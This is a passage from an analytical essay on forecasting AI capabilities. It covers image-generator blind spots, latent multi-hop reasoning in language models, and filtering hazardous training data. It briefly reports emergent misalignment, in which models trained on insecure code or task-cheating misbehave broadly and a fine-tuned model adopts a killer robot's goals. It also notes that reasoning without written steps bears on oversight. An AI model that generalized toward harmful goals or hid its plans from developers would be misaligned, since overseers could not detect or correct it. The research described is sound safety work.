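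By October 2026, the repair had spread very unevenly. When Cazzaniga gave 20 current models the times in digits, three models got every clock right in all nine of their pictures, eleven never got all three clocks right in any picture, and six were in between. Hardly any model was close to the overall success rate of 34%. Even models from the same company differed. Seedream 5 Pro was right every time and Seedream 5 Lite never was, while Google's Nano Banana 2.1 succeeded in seven of its nine pictures and its Nano Banana Pro in none. On a second platform, Nano Banana Pro succeeded in 3 out of 18. Someone who tested only Flux.3 or Ideogram 4.5 could have concluded that the failure was as persistent as before.

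A model can also keep defaulting to one configuration after the blind spot is gone. When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10, yet it drew other times perfectly on request. Ideogram 4.5 set only 6 of 27 to 10:10 but never got a full set of requested times right. Counting how often a model draws 10:10 unprompted, as Güzelant and colleagues did, therefore doesn't show whether it can draw other times.

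It is harder to tell whether newer models can draw left-handed writers. PetaPixel published its six failures in February 2025. That summer, a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten asked GPT-4o for a woman writing with her left hand while wearing a watch set to 3:20, among other details, and got many errors. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, with prompts that named no hand. The model drew right-handed actions more often in sport than in everyday tasks such as writing notes and peeling fruit. At least some of the everyday pictures were therefore not clearly right-handed, which suggests that the model can draw a left-handed action. This doesn't show that it will draw one when explicitly asked, and nobody seems to have published a dated, repeated test of such requests.

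Image generators still had trouble with the word "left" in 2026. Will Keleher asks every new one for the silhouette of a spider missing its left front leg. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he reports that the new model was the first to come close. It removed a leg, but the wrong one. Further attempts produced a spider with five legs.

| Failure | Publicized | First documented pass | Failures at or after that date |
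|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's five scenes | June 2022 | June 2025 by the official grading | GPT-4o failed on a more complicated scene. |
| Davis's 17 prompts | September and October 2022 | 13 passed by July 2025 | GPT-4o failed on the other four. |
| Wine glass full to the brim | early 2025 | March 2025 | Imagen 3, Grok 3, Copilot and Flux failed that month. |
| Clock at a requested time | by January 2025 | April 2026 | Eleven of 20 current models failed every time in October 2026. |
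| Person writing left-handed | February 2025 | none established | GPT-4o made errors in a complicated scene in mid-2025. |
| Spider without its left front leg | 2025 | none by the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 | All the models Keleher tried failed. |

The documented failures lasted from a few weeks to about three years after they became public. Some had existed before then, so these periods understate how long they lasted.

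What changed in a system between two tests can also matter more than when the tests were run. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that adds reasoning, tools and live web search to image generation, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). If a failure is fixed only in such a mode, the surrounding system may have become better at planning and checking pictures while the part that draws them changed much less. The fix would still count in a forecast of what the whole system can do, but it would be much weaker evidence about the limits of learning from pictures.

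### Reading a clock

Reading the time from a picture of a clock is a different task from drawing a clock that shows a given time, and a different kind of model usually does it, so progress on one task should not count as progress on the other.

The main test is ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025. A model has to decide whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, report the hours, minutes and whatever else is on the dial. Further questions ask it to add time, rotate a hand or convert the time to another zone. The best model at the launch scored 13.3%, while people scored 89.1%, as The Decoder reported in *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Models had trouble reading the dial, not doing the arithmetic. By April 2026, the best model score had reached 50.1%, against 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The human score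 differed slightly between the reports, so the tests may have differed too, but that could hardly explain a rise of 37 points. Both model scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

More reasoning did not obviously help. On an intermediate version of the ClockBench site's leaderboard, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% and its "thinking" version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while two GPT-5 versions that reason for longer scored 11.1%. Clock reading is therefore an exception to the idea that a language model can get around its blind spots by writing out more steps. If a model misreads where the hands are, its reasoning starts from the wrong information.

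Safar keeps the full set of clocks private, so companies could not have trained on those exact pictures. This makes the rise in scores more informative than most fixes to documented failures, although companies could have trained on many other clocks.

### Passing once and passing every time

Many of the dates in the table depend on a single success, or on a best picture out of several. Alexander's bet had this built in. If a model gets a scene right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten pictures is

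1 − (1 − p)^10.

Under this rule, a model that got a scene right only 7% of the time would have a 52% chance of passing that prompt. GPT-4o evidently did far better, but the rule could not have distinguished it from such a model.

Results depend on settings as well as luck. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) asked the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a crowded scene with a raccoon hidden in it. He could not find a raccoon in the first picture. When he used the same prompt with a higher quality setting and a larger size, the raccoon was easy to spot. Someone who stopped after the first picture would have recorded a failure. When another user asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in a picture where Willison had found none, it added a raccoon and circled that, which is a reason to be careful with automatic graders.

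In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between succeeding once and succeeding consistently. Their test has 544 questions about text and pictures that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. It does not cover image generation. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in total, they averaged 86%.

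If each answer independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Among the twelve best models, in most groups with any error, the model made errors on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

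Rerunning one exact prompt can mislead in both directions, because a persistent failure may come from one odd question rather than a missing skill, and a model that now answers correctly may still fail a close variant. Some of the errors also resemble an image generator's default configurations, but in text. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed the condition it depended on.

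### Which failures become famous

People rarely make videos about prompts that work, so the famous cases make models look more limited than a random sample of rare configurations would.

The same selection can make progress look faster than it is, because some failures are recorded only because of bad luck. For example, each original question in Humanity's First Exam had to produce at least one error in 20 tries, four from each of five models. If all five models answered a question correctly 95% of the time, it would still have a 64% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.95^20). A single retest would probably give a correct answer, which would look like an improvement even if the models hadn't changed. This problem affects the wine glass and the clocks much less than the left-handed writer, because people have tried them many times.

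People also notice fixes to famous failures sooner. Thousands of people try the wine glass prompt on every new model and post the result if it works, so the first success becomes public almost at once. Hardly anyone tries Keleher's spider, so a fix could go unnoticed. People don't usually report when a failure comes back, even though newer or more expensive models can do worse, as Nano Banana Pro did on clocks.

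Finally, once a prompt becomes famous, developers can target that failure directly. Rapidata's fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion suggests that this can take little work, and a large company could easily do the same for any failure that was embarrassing enough. Patterson raised the possibility that OpenAI did this for the wine glass, but there is no public evidence that it did. The speed of the fix is only slight evidence against the idea. The video came late in the model's development, which left little time to respond, but fine-tuning can be quick and the problem was probably known earlier.

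### Targeted fixes or general progress

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but argued that it showed little about whether models had mastered combining elements in general. His main objection was that developers can add training data for any known problem, and a prompt that has been public for years may end up in the training data anyway. His evidence was a new prompt for five characters on a stage, in order from left to right: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a wheelless bicycle. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

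Alexander sees general progress in the same history. *My Bet* (2022) describes a cycle in which a critic shows that a new AI fails at a trivial task and says the task requires true intelligence. Alexander expected larger models of much the same kind to solve such problems, and in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) he pointed out that later versions of GPT already avoided most of the failures on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had changed.

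Publicity cannot fully explain why these failures were fixed. The five prompts in the bet were public for about two and a half years before any model clearly passed more than two of them. GPT-4o also did well on some new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. The reader who retested GPT-4o for Astral Codex Ten deliberately changed one of Marcus's old examples to a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, with a white cylinder nearby, and GPT-4o drew it correctly.

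The new prompts that failed were mostly harder. Marcus's stage has at least five unusual things to get right, besides their order. A model that got each one right 80% of the time would get all five right in 33% of its pictures, and would fail four times in a row about 20% of the time. GPT-4o was probably worse than this, since its first picture contained three errors, but the comparison with the bet is still unequal. The model also failed on Alexander's own harder prompt, which put a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline in one picture. A later ChatGPT image model failed when Marcus asked it for a tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, he contrasts the tandem with an ordinary labelled bicycle, which the model drew with only a few errors and which exists in hundreds of versions online. But a tandem with luggage also has more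 parts to get wrong, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

A fair test of whether targeted training explains a famous prompt's improvement would compare it with fresh variants. Researchers would write the variants before the new model came out, keep them off the internet, and confirm that the old model failed on them about as often as on the famous prompt. Then they would run the famous prompt and the variants on both models, generating enough pictures to estimate each success rate. Suppose the success rate on the famous prompt rises from 5% to 95%. If the rate on the variants rises from 5% to 90%, targeted training can explain very little of the gain. If it rises only to 15%, targeted training probably explains most of the gain.

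The variants should also differ from the original by varying amounts, because a fix can be narrow without being limited to one sentence. In the case of the wine glass, the possible results would be roughly these:

| What improves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the famous prompt | The developer trained on that request, or something very close to it. |
| Wine glasses at any requested level | The developer added varied pictures of wine glasses. |
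| Flutes, jugs and other vessels at unusual levels | The model has learned fill level as a quantity that applies to many objects. |
| Unrelated settings too, such as the angle of a half-open door | The model has become better at rare configurations in general. |

The models that passed Cazzaniga's clock test can't have done so just by training on well-known test prompts, because 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 were not famous test times, and three different times in one picture is an unusual request. But their developers could have trained them on clocks showing every possible time.

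Repeated testing gradually uses up fresh prompts, because sending a prompt to a company's service reveals it to the company. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private, choosing the public ones so that the two sets would rank models similarly. If later models improve much more on the public questions, that will be direct evidence of training for the test. Kelly and colleagues suggest extending the method to generated images, where no comparable private set of rare configurations seems to exist yet.

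## What language models infer from facts they were never given

A fact withheld from a language model's training data is a closer substitute for a dangerous capability than any picture is. Whether the model can work out the fact from the rest of its training data depends on out-of-context reasoning. This means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training, without those facts or any written reasoning steps appearing in the prompt or the answer.

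A language model can infer a new fact deductively, by joining facts it learned separately. For example, to answer immediately when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, it must get from Swift to 1989, and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela, without writing anything down. A model can also infer inductively, by finding a pattern across many examples, none of which reveals the pattern by itself.

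### The unnamed city

The best-known study of the inductive form, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), addressed a problem with censoring training data. Even if a developer deletes every statement of a hazardous fact, descriptions of standard laboratory methods may still contain hints that a model could piece together. The study tested harmless versions of this, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with fewer runs on GPT-4.

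For one task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned the model on distances and compass directions between the labelled cities and named ones. One example might put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. In principle, that places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually picks out one. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only named cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not identify City 50337 just from its being close to Brussels.

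After this training, they asked the model for the city's name, its country and a food commonly eaten there. The prompts contained no distances, the model could not write out its reasoning, and no training example had asked questions like these. GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 examples per city, and its estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. It named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave the right food an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. These scores were well above a baseline that measured how readily the model gave the same answers for the wrong labels.

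The other four tasks hid different kinds of pattern:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of labelled coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models leaned the right way between biases of 0.7 and 0.8. |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | What each function computes | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but had trouble with more complex ones. |
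| Mixture of functions | Outputs from either of two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline. |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. |

The coin result is more impressive than its accuracy suggests. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate documents. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 relevant examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The trained model therefore probably inferred the patterns during training rather than recalling examples and working from them when it answered.

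GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They left out the functions task because of the cost. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so the improvement was in what it inferred. But success varied a lot with the prompt's wording and between training runs. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

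### A new label for something familiar

The city task is an imperfect model of censorship because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. When the study came out, one reader suggested that fine-tuning had only connected a new label to an existing concept. A model might have no such concept for a hazardous fact that was missing from its original training. The function results partly address this objection, since GPT-3.5 also did well on functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are probably rare in ordinary text. However, GPT-3.5 could already add, so it had the components of x + 883 before fine-tuning too.

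Experiments with invented words fit the reader's explanation. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) trained only the numerical representations of new words, using relations such as a < b and b < c. The models mostly did better than chance on unseen conclusions such as a < c, but not consistently on every question. Training had organized the new words' representations in ways that matched the relations, so the researchers concluded that most of the reasoning had happened during training.

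A model can also learn a pattern without being able to describe it. One of the researchers behind the functions task later found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well the models predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range and how well they wrote the functions' definitions. Asking a model to state a withheld fact could therefore miss knowledge that affects its other answers.

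The remaining documents must also contain enough evidence. A set of distances determines a city's position, but people learned some facts only through long series of experiments, and text that omits the results may not imply those facts. The city task cannot show whether the remaining documents imply a particular hazardous fact, so tests on models trained without such material are more informative.

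### Weird generalization

In later experiments, models generalized broadly from narrow training, in ways the training did not target. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes several of these experiments. A model fine-tuned on insecure computer code could describe its own habit, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Models trained on insecure code, risky financial advice or ways of cheating on tasks began to misbehave in many unrelated areas. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, it began to act in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Researchers call such results weird generalization.

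The beer-like liquid in Rapidata's full wine glasses may be a mild visual counterpart.

Another experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which a robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in later ones. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the protector's goals. When the prompt set the scene in 1984, the year of the first film, the model sometimes took on the killer's goals instead, although nothing in the training examples had rewarded that.

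One reader found this less surprising after looking at the training examples, because the goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognize the character and make sense of the switch in 1984. The researchers agreed that a fan might have predicted it, but replied that developers usually won't know which of a model's many pieces of background knowledge could produce such an effect. They added that a fan could also reasonably have predicted that the model would keep protecting the heroine in 1984, since the protector says in one of the later films, and in the training examples, that he has guarded her since 1973.

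The second reply is stronger. If either outcome would have seemed natural afterwards, a good explanation of the one that occurred is little evidence that anyone could have forecast it. The exchange took place after the results were known, so it can't settle how predictable they were. A better test would be to show people the training examples and have them write down a probability for each outcome before training the model. The model switched sides only some of the time, so a useful forecast would also have had to estimate how often.

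### Joining facts learned separately

Language models have had more trouble with deduction, even in very simple cases. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. For instance, a model that had learned about an invented opera only from the sentence "Ida Brandt composed *Night Harbour*" might be unable to name the composer when given the opera.

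The reversal curse has exceptions. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models only to compute a function's output from its input, but the models could also compute the input from the output. The researchers suspect this worked because the functions were simple and the models could already invert them.

A two-hop question requires joining two facts, or hops. Early language models often failed on these questions even when they could recall each fact separately, a failure researchers call the compositionality gap. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internal activity found that a model often correctly retrieves the intermediate fact but doesn't use it in its later layers. A model has a fixed number of layers for producing each word, so it may sometimes run out of layers before it can look up the second fact.

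Correct answers are hard to interpret because the model may have seen the question and answer together in training. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models answered questions that required joining two invented facts with high accuracy when they wrote out their steps, but failed when they didn't. Even without written steps, they could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one they already knew. The researchers had no good explanation for this difference between invented and real facts, but one idea was that a model can only link two facts if the item they share also occurs in many others. If so, well-known facts from textbooks would be easier to join than details that appear in only one document.

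In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used real facts but left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Models succeeded 80% of the time when the item linking the subject to the answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A forecaster who tested only countries would have thought the problem nearly solved. A single limit for each model seems as implausible for text as it does for images.

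Longer chains are harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly.

### How quickly the results changed

Ryan Greenblatt built a new set of questions about real facts for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out.) One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Guessing the most common answers would get less than 5% of the questions right.

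Without writing out its steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so used a workaround, but estimated a slightly under 10% chance that this had greatly inflated its scores.

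Greenblatt obtained the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more text to process. Without the numbers, Gemini got 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right, and Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. Unlike SeedSelect's reference photographs, the numbers contain no information about the answer, so the gain is clearer evidence that the models already had the ability.

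Finding the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 combined two or three facts perfectly and combined four correctly more than 75% of the time, still without writing any intermediate steps.

The same post includes results that bear on a forecast from January 2023, when the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. He set up two questions on the prediction market Manifold about whether a model could do this by 2026. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces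 on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini got this right 80% of the time with the added numbers, while Opus 4.5 never did.

Greenblatt judged the forecast wrong, which seems fair, though Gemini correctly answered only 36% of a larger set of similar questions. The cube question is easier than most of that set because six is a small, familiar number. As with the famous image prompts, the model's success on one well-known example made it look better at similar questions than it was.

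By September 2026 these scores were out of date. Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 24 new questions in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). Several of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named. They differ in how many steps it takes to identify the city:

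| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Ulm" replaced by Einstein's city of birth | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts, so the gap between 70% and 62% could be chance. But the overall decline is clear, and it indicates Astra's limit much better than one failed question could. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

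Forecasts based on the earlier trend failed quickly. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors had tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each model, they estimated how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without written steps. The estimate was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Estimates for successive models had doubled roughly every year since 2019, so they expected about seven minutes by 2028.

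In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), the same group put Astra's time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Many of the tests were too easy for Astra, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed it would fail all of them, which makes the estimate rough. When they instead dropped the tests on which Astra had scored close to the maximum, which probably understates its ability, they still got about nine minutes. On a test of following chains of up to ten lookups, GPT-5.5 had scored 63% and Astra scored 100%.

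The improvement may have come from a change in design. Astra is a "looped" model, which runs its internal results through the same layers more than once, and Subramani suspects that this gives it extra chances to retrieve facts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Forecasts that extend a trend assume that the next model will resemble the last. That assumption had already failed for pictures when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's image tool.

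Training a larger model on ordinary text does not always teach it to combine facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to eight billion parameters from scratch and tested them on what may be the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The largest models of the standard design were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill. He recommends including examples of such reasoning early in training.

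### What written steps change

Failures on two-hop questions resemble image generators' blind spots. In both cases, a model has the parts but cannot combine them. Newer models avoid many of these failures, though progress has been uneven.

Failure without written steps is weak evidence about what a language model can do with them. When Opus 4.5 had to answer Greenblatt's questions immediately, it did worse than Opus 4, which puts it below 31% on two-hop questions. When the same model could reason in writing first, it got 96.8% right overall and more than 95% for every number of hops, including the four-hop questions that no model in the study could answer immediately.

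Writing out intermediate answers helps because it turns one hard question into several easy ones. Once the model has written "Tesla died at 86", it only has to name element 86. Opus 4.5 answered single-hop questions correctly 99.7% of the time, so four independent steps would all succeed about 98.8% of the time (0.997⁴), only slightly above its actual accuracy.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained only on short chains of written reasoning could produce much longer ones, as long as a limited stretch of the preceding text was enough to determine which steps could come next. In that case, the model can learn the individual steps from a modest number of examples and reuse them in new sequences. Many real problems will not meet this condition, because a late step may depend on something from much earlier.

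The score with written steps is usually the relevant one for forecasting dangerous capabilities, because people who use a model to solve a hard problem will let it write out its reasoning. The score without written steps matters more for oversight, because developers can read a harmful plan if the model has to write it out.

Writing out steps cannot make up for a missing or mistaken part, as the ClockBench results suggested. A model that had never learned Tesla's age at death, and could neither infer it nor look it up, would answer "radon" only by luck, however much it wrote.

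## Models trained with hazardous material removed

Data filtering means removing chosen material from training data so that a model does not learn it. It is a fairly direct way to test whether harmful abilities can arise without harmful examples. So far, image generators trained without unsafe pictures have still produced some, but language models trained without specialist biology or medicine texts have lacked most of what they would otherwise have known about those subjects.

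### Image generators trained without unsafe pictures

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on each of seven versions of the collection. One version left out every flagged picture, and the others varied the share of unsafe pictures or the total number of pictures.

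Each finished model received 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning they asked for something unsafe. The adversarial prompts covered nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. LlavaGuard also evaluated the results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe pictures among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe output |
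|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000, including duplicates | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, including duplicates | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

On harmless prompts, every model's unsafe rate was between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the training data made a difference only when someone asked for unsafe pictures.

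The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in the training data, the unsafe rate was 20.6% for the model trained on the full collection and 26.2% for the model trained on one million pictures. All seven models trained for 100,000 steps, so the model with the smaller collection also saw each unsafe picture more often. But when the researchers trained another model, with an unsafe share of 0.6%, for twice as long, its unsafe rate barely changed (18.4% to 18.8%). This is some evidence, from a single run, that share also matters more than number for rare configurations such as unusual clock times.

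Friedrich and colleagues summarized the results with a curve, where p is the unsafe share in per cent:

unsafe output ≈ 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16).

The second term levels off quickly, reaching half its maximum at p = 1.2. The formula has four constants fitted to seven results, so its exact shape is uncertain. The 16.6 that remains when p is zero is the important number for forecasting dangerous capabilities.

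That number is approximate. The researchers retrained the model without unsafe pictures from five random seeds and generated five sets of pictures from each. The unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, averaging 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for the original collection. Results also varied between runs of the same prompt. When the researchers ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and the rest sometimes did.

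### Where the remaining unsafe pictures come from

To test whether the unsafe output came from training pictures that LlavaGuard had missed, Friedrich and colleagues added three other classifiers and kept only the pictures that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, but unsafe output fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. When they compared two collections of about 769,000 pictures, the stricter filter lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%.

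The size of the drop makes sense. At least two of the other three classifiers agreed in flagging only 1.0% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed. In the main experiment, an unsafe share of 1.2% added four percentage points to unsafe output, so the pictures LlavaGuard missed should add about three or four. Unless all four classifiers miss the same unsafe pictures, most of the remaining unsafe output must have another source.

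Generated training pictures do not explain it either. A model trained on 1.49 million real photographs that had passed LlavaGuard's filter had a higher unsafe rate, 23.1%. Using a larger model made little difference. With 3.6 billion parameters and no flagged training pictures, the unsafe rate was 16.3%.

The text encoder made more difference. The rate was 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Friedrich and colleagues also calculated the average difference between how the standard encoder represented unsafe and safe prompts, and removed that component during generation. This did not lower the rate (15.6% before, 16.8% after), so no single, easily removed signal from the encoder seems to be responsible.

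The researchers conclude that the image-generating part of the model probably composes unsafe images from individually safe ones. This is plausible, since a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid has most of what it needs to draw a violent scene. But they reached this conclusion by elimination. They did not trace any unsafe output back to safe training images, or remove the suspected parts to see whether the output disappeared.

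Some images may also be flagged as unsafe because they are badly drawn. On a smaller set of prompts, one model trained without flagged pictures had an unsafe rate of 33.5% after 25,000 steps and 15.6% after 100,000. The model is unlikely to have learned more about violence or nudity by the earlier point, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging distorted bodies and unclear shapes. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a model for too long, the resulting visual artifacts also set off the classifier. Finished models draw better, but some of their pictures could be flagged for the same reason.

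Knowledge of unsafe content may also have come in through other components. The generator used a ready-made text encoder, and ready-made image-recognition networks helped guide its training. Friedrich and colleagues filtered the pictures used to train the generator, but not the data used to train these other networks. A stricter experiment would filter the data for every component, though that would cost much more.

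The effect of later training is also ambiguous. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The fine-tuning may have brought out an existing ability, as Park and colleagues did with hidden combinations of colour and size. But it also made the pictures more realistic, which may have made LlavaGuard more likely to flag them.

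### What an unsafe picture has in common with a dangerous capability

The study defines "unsafe" broadly. Of the 16.6 percentage points, violence accounted for 5.0, weapons or drugs for 2.9, nudity for 2.7, sexual content for 2.4 and disasters or emergencies for 1.4. A picture of a rifle or a flood might count as unsafe, though a model's ability to draw one would be unsurprising. The total also varied by classifier, with the other three giving the same model unsafe rates of 9.2% to 19.3%.

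Unsafe pictures are also easy to draw. Many different pictures count as violent, and the classifier may flag even a crude one. A wine glass filled to the brim is much harder to get right, because the wine has to be at one particular level. This may be why image generators can produce unsafe pictures without having trained on any, yet fail to draw a full wine glass.

In this respect, a dangerous capability is more like the wine glass. A picture can be disturbing because of what it appears to show, but instructions that look right can still fail because of a single wrong step. The 16.6% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often filtering would fail to prevent a dangerous capability. Trials of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work come much closer to measuring that.

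Friedrich and colleagues' result is still useful evidence against the simpler claim that a model can produce only the kinds of things that were in its training data. It is especially relevant to harms that depend on appearance, such as fake pictures of violence.

### Language models trained without specialist biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of training data. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then searched the training data for those terms. In the full version of the filter, any document containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all such documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller collection used in the final stage of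 training. Every version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything. They tested the models with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model evaluated each answer without seeing the others.

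| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, with the classifier added in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat stand-in, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat stand-in, answers evaluated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests. When the filtered models couldn't compare the options, they scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they lost almost half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

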